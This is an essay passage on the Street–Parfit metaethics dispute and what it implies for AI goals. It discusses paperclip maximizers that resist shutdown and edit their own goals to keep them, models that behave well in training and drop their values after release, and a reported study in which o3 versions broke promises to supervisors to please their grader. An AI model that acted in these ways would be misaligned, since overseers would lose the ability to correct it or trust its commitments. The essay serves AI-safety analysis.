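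Katzke accepts the criticism of the example but not the conclusion. A creature that valued both its own death and the survival of all creatures would have conflicting values, neither of which is a means to the other. Such a conflict could show that a final value is mistaken. Katzke's point answers the charge as Parfit worded it, since constructivists can say that many people's final values are wrong. It doesn't apply to Caligula or the coherent Tuesday man, whose values have no such conflict. These are the cases that matter to Parfit, because a value may fit with a person's other values and still not be worth having.

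### The lottery

Street's best answer to Parfit may be that realism is worse. Realists hold that there are truths about value independent of our attitudes. They say that evolution made us sympathetic and cooperative, that sympathy and cooperation are good, and that evolution therefore led us roughly the right way. Street compares this to insisting, with no independent evidence, that one has won the New York Lottery. She argues that if realism were true, at most one of the many coherent sets of values would be correct, and ours would probably be wrong, as would those of Caligula, the grass-counter and the hand-clasper.

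Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, objects to the odds in the lottery comparison. We give each lottery ticket the same chance because we know the winner is drawn at random, but no random draw settled whether pain is bad. Chappell thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad than that it is good, and he sees nothing incoherent in starting from there. Street might answer that he ought to spread his confidence more evenly, whatever his own standards are. But then she would be appealing to a normative truth independent of his attitudes, and she denies that such truths exist.

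This seems to show that the realist is consistent. But a coherent Tuesday man could defend himself the same way, by saying that it is overwhelmingly likely that Tuesday pain doesn't matter and that no lottery decided the question. Chappell acknowledges that mistaken views can have the same structure as correct ones, but says the mistaken ones are "just wrong on the substance." His reply lets realists keep their view of the Tuesday man but gives the man no reason to share it.

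Parfit made a similar point about clocks. We can't show that a clock is right without assuming something about the time, but this doesn't show that the clock is wrong. He also conceded that if evolution had produced most of our normative beliefs, this would count strongly against our ability to respond to what makes them credible, but he argued that evolution had not done so. Chappell thinks Parfit shouldn't have made this concession, because if evolution didn't cause the beliefs, some other natural process did, and it is unclear why that would be any better.

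Katia Vavova offers realists another defense. She argues that if we can't use any of the beliefs in question to check those beliefs, we can't trust our senses either. And if we set aside all our moral beliefs, we lose our grounds for thinking that evolution led us astray, because that also depends on a view about what is good. Katzke replies that Street can borrow this premise from realists, who already believe that what is good and what is adaptive are not always the same. That is fair, but most realists also believe they know roughly where the two overlap, and Street can't borrow the first belief and ignore the second.

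### Mistakes by one's own standards

Street's theory is meant to provide some objectivity without realism. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) distinguishes two senses of objectivity: that people can be wrong about their reasons, and that different people will agree about what is true. Street doesn't promise agreement, but she does say that people are often wrong by their own standards. The most damaging of Greif's five objections is to her account of how this happens.

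Street wants to work out people's reasons without assuming any normative truths, so she uses only rules that are part of what valuing is. Greif is willing to grant her rule about necessary means, which her example of the traveler to Rome illustrates. He challenges her rule that when values conflict, the deeper, more strongly held ones take priority.

Greif tests this rule on Joe, who enjoys smoking but cares more about his long-term health. If Joe begins with his health, he should conclude that he ought not to smoke, but if he begins with smoking, he will conclude that he doesn't need to live so long. The second way of reasoning may seem bad, but Joe is clearly still valuing something. If he weren't, nobody could underestimate one of their own values. The priority of stronger values is therefore a substantive claim about how people should reason, rather than part of what valuing is. Street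 had hoped to do without such claims.

The objection applies only to people whose values conflict, which excludes Caligula and the coherent Tuesday man but includes the ordinary people Street relies on when she says that hardly anyone has reason to be cruel. A manager who enjoys humiliating his staff probably also wants to be a decent person, and Street would say that if his wish to be decent is deeper, he is wrong to humiliate them. If Greif is right, she can say this only by assuming that he ought to put his deeper values first, whether or not he agrees.

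## What the dispute implies for artificial agents with arbitrary goals, 2012 to 2026

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used Parfit's Tuesday man to explain his orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. An artificial mind need not care about food, safety or reputation, as evolved creatures tend to. Its only final goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, much as Rawls's grass-counter counts blades of grass.

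Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, including skill at prediction and planning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers, including Parfit, use it for something more demanding. He quotes the Tuesday example but takes no stand on whether the man is irrational. Even if the man lacks a sensitivity to "objective reason" that full rationality might require, he could still be a superb planner and therefore very intelligent. Similarly, Bostrom allows that perhaps anyone who fully understood moral facts would act on them, but he holds that a machine could plan superbly without being able to understand them. He concentrates on intelligence because it is more useful for predicting what a system will do.

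Parfit's man, in the passage Bostrom quotes, minds pain normally once Tuesday arrives, which makes him an odd model for a very capable machine. Bostrom also argues that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals from changing, because they are more likely to achieve their present goals if they still have them later. On Monday, a good planner with the man's preferences would want to stop his Tuesday self from canceling the operation. If he could edit his own goals, he could do this by making himself indifferent to Tuesday pain on Tuesdays too. Bostrom doesn't discuss this, but it suggests that a capable machine that started out like Parfit's man would turn itself into something like Street's Indy.

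### Possibility, error and training

Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It leaves open whether an agent with a bizarre goal is making a mistake, and whether anyone's training methods will produce such an agent.

Street and Parfit wrote about people, so applying their views to machines takes some inference. Both seem to accept that an agent could reason well and still have strange goals. Street holds that no particular values follow from being an agent, so a machine could reason flawlessly and want only paperclips. Parfit's example is about a man who knows the facts and thinks clearly but is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, so Parfit needs such a man to be possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues directly that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealized mathematical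 models and as physically possible machines.

Parfit can accept all this and still say that the machine fails to respond to real reasons. He would have to reject the orthogonality thesis only if "intelligence" included responding to those reasons, and Bostrom's definition doesn't include that. The thesis also doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone. Bostrom notes that even if a machine's beliefs about what is good motivated it to some extent, a stronger built-in desire could outweigh them.

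The forum post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* uses the Tuesday man to cast doubt on Bostrom's thesis. Its argument depends on moral realism, which the author considers about 85% likely. The author also proposes a wager based on the claim that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. If the wager has even odds of succeeding, there is a 7.5% chance that realism is false and the wager fails. But the wager could at most give people a reason to act as if realism were true. It doesn't make a machine any more likely to discover moral truths or care about them. It also assumes, with Parfit, that nothing matters without realism, which Street rejects.

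Neither philosopher's theory settles what goals training will produce. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people infer from the theoretical possibility of bizarre goals that real systems will probably have them, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicting that training will leave AI systems with alien drives and that these will lead to catastrophe as the systems become more powerful. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes this concern seriously but finds it less worrying at intermediate levels of capability, because developers don't have to build systems that pursue long-term goals as hard as they can. This disagreement is about engineering, and either side could accept either philosopher's view of the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays.

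### A coherent paperclip maximizer

On Street's theory, a very capable machine whose only final value is the number of paperclips in the world would have conclusive reason to melt down an inhabited city for the steel if that would produce the most paperclips. Someone could change its mind with a relevant fact, for example that the city's factories will make more paperclips if it leaves them running. If the machine also valued keeping its agreements, and valued this more deeply, someone could point out that it had promised to spare the city. But it values only paperclips, so it has no such conflict. The machine would already know that the residents will suffer, and this would give it no reason to stop.

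The residents have excellent reasons to shut the machine down, just as Caligula's neighbors have reason to lock him up. The machine also has reasons to resist, because it will make more paperclips if it keeps running with the same goal. Street's theory therefore allows that the two sides could fight to the death without either making a mistake.

Parfit would say that the residents' agony counts against melting the city whatever the machine wants. Neither the Tuesday case nor his later Agony Argument can establish this, because both concern a person's own future pain, and a machine that feels nothing has none to avoid. To show that the machine is missing a reason, Parfit needs to claim that other people's agony gives every agent a reason. In 1984 he allowed that a man with no concern for others could be rational, but his later objection about Caligula applies better to the machine.

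Even if Parfit is right, the residents are safe only if the machine recognizes these reasons and acts on them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) uses the term "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined requirement that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels it to act accordingly. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues more hopefully that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also points out that moral agents can break moral laws, so moral agency alone doesn't seem to be enough to keep the residents safe.

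Objective values might not favor humans either. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A perfectly moral machine would have strong reason to rearrange all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave the Milky Way to humans.

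Street's evolutionary argument also makes it harder to trust a machine to find independent moral truths. A machine that learned about value from human writing would start from judgments that natural selection had shaped, and would have to test some of them against others, as we do. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, apply arguments of this kind, including Street's, to the problem of giving AI systems appropriate values. They observe that earlier work on the problem had not discussed such arguments. They worry, among other things, that a system might behave well throughout training, then encounter an evolutionary argument against its values after release and abandon those values.

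Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism completely removes this worry, even though it makes values depend on our attitudes. On a simple constructivist view, whatever would survive fully informed reflection is right. If learning where a belief came from would lead people to drop it, its evolutionary history still counts against it. But if the paperclip maximizer never believed that paperclips were good independently of its own attitudes, learning where its goal came from would give it nothing to correct.

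### Whether a smarter machine would reconsider its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that superintelligent AI will escape human control requires a greater degree of the general intelligence that humans have. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without questioning the goal. A generally intelligent machine could presumably reflect on its goals, as people do, and revise them.

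Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary superintelligent program that plays Go. People who worry about AI risk expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they don't expect it to realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because a machine that can think about things outside the game, such as its power supply, should also be able to ask whether the game is worth winning.

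Häggström agrees that a machine could ask whether to change its goal. But it needs a standard to compare two goals, and while it is deciding, its only standard is its current goal. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will work out which choice leads to more paperclips, and will nearly always keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy paperclips unless it adopts the new goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer then adopts the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

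Häggström answers the Go example in the same way. The program can consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, but to it "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, so it correctly rejects the thought as false. Parfit would surely reply that this changes the subject, because people who say that killing everyone would be bad don't mean that it would lead to fewer wins at Go. Häggström admits that his defense is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a superintelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which would be false if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. He concludes only that the risk remains unless we are certain of the Tall Order, which he doubts.

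Street's theory suggests a position between these two. Müller and Cannon consider whether relativism could rescue the argument for AI risk, but they take relativism to mean that any goal is as good as any other and that reflecting on goals is impossible. Street is a relativist, but on her theory people can reflect on their goals and find them mistaken. A machine with many values could do the same, but one that values only paperclips couldn't, however intelligent it is, because it has no other value to test that one against. If Street is right, how far reflection could change a machine's goals depends more on the variety of its values than on its intelligence.

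### Evolved values and learned ones

So far we have assumed that the paperclip maximizer *values* paperclips. Street's theory applies only to agents that make value judgments, and some machines may make none. A chess program assigns scores to positions, but we don't have to suppose that it thinks winning is worthwhile. Bostrom allows for superintelligent systems so alien that they have no clear counterparts of beliefs or desires. If a system like that filled the world with paperclips, Street's theory wouldn't imply that it had any reason to. It couldn't be right or wrong about value, though it could be just as dangerous as a maximizer with a coherent standpoint.

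Large language models are harder to classify, because they produce sentences that express value judgments. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that they have "acquired preferences" and not "inherent values". Living things die unless they maintain themselves, and natural selection gave them a drive to do so. A language model has no such drive, and its goals come from its users. On Street's theory, this difference in origin wouldn't matter by itself, because an agent's reasons depend on its values, whatever produced them. The relevant question would be whether a model's preferences are settled and connected enough to form a standpoint by whose standards it could be mistaken.

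Heylighen also uses evolution to argue against applying the orthogonality thesis to language models. In animals, he says, intelligence and values evolved together, and values direct attention to what is relevant. Without such a filter, an agent would face too many possibilities to consider. Even in chess, about 30 options per turn for 60 turns gives roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences of moves. Language models avoid this problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and they absorb human values in the process. Heylighen therefore thinks a model asked to maximize paperclip production has zero probability of proposing to use human flesh.

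Street and Heylighen agree that natural selection shaped human values, but Street asks whether we can trust those values to match independent truths, while Heylighen asks whether intelligence can work without values like them. His argument is some evidence that models trained on human writing will start with fairly familiar values. It doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about possibility, because an agent can need a filter for relevance without needing a humane one. Chess programs play far better than people without examining every sequence of moves, and winning is the only goal they need. Heylighen would answer that chess is a closed world, unlike real life. But "zero probability" is too strong even for language models, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, and the scoring may favor something the developers didn't want.

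Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested one way this can happen. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers wanted or whatever it believed its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, would reward. These usually coincide, so the researchers separated them by training two copies of the model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; the second copy's documents reverse the two preferences.

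Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, on a coding task that required it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. The model also increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers on harmless matters of coding style.

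This is good evidence that training can make a model follow something other than its developers' wishes, but weaker evidence that it produces bizarre final goals. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. For Street, this difference would determine what the model has reason to do. If a model with a coherent standpoint valued approval above everything else, it would not be making a mistake by breaking a promise to get it. If it wanted approval only to avoid modification, it would have no reason to please a grader that no longer had any influence over its future. Testing a model that believes its grader has no such influence could help distinguish the two, though a model that kept pleasing the grader might also be acting out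 of habit, without valuing anything.
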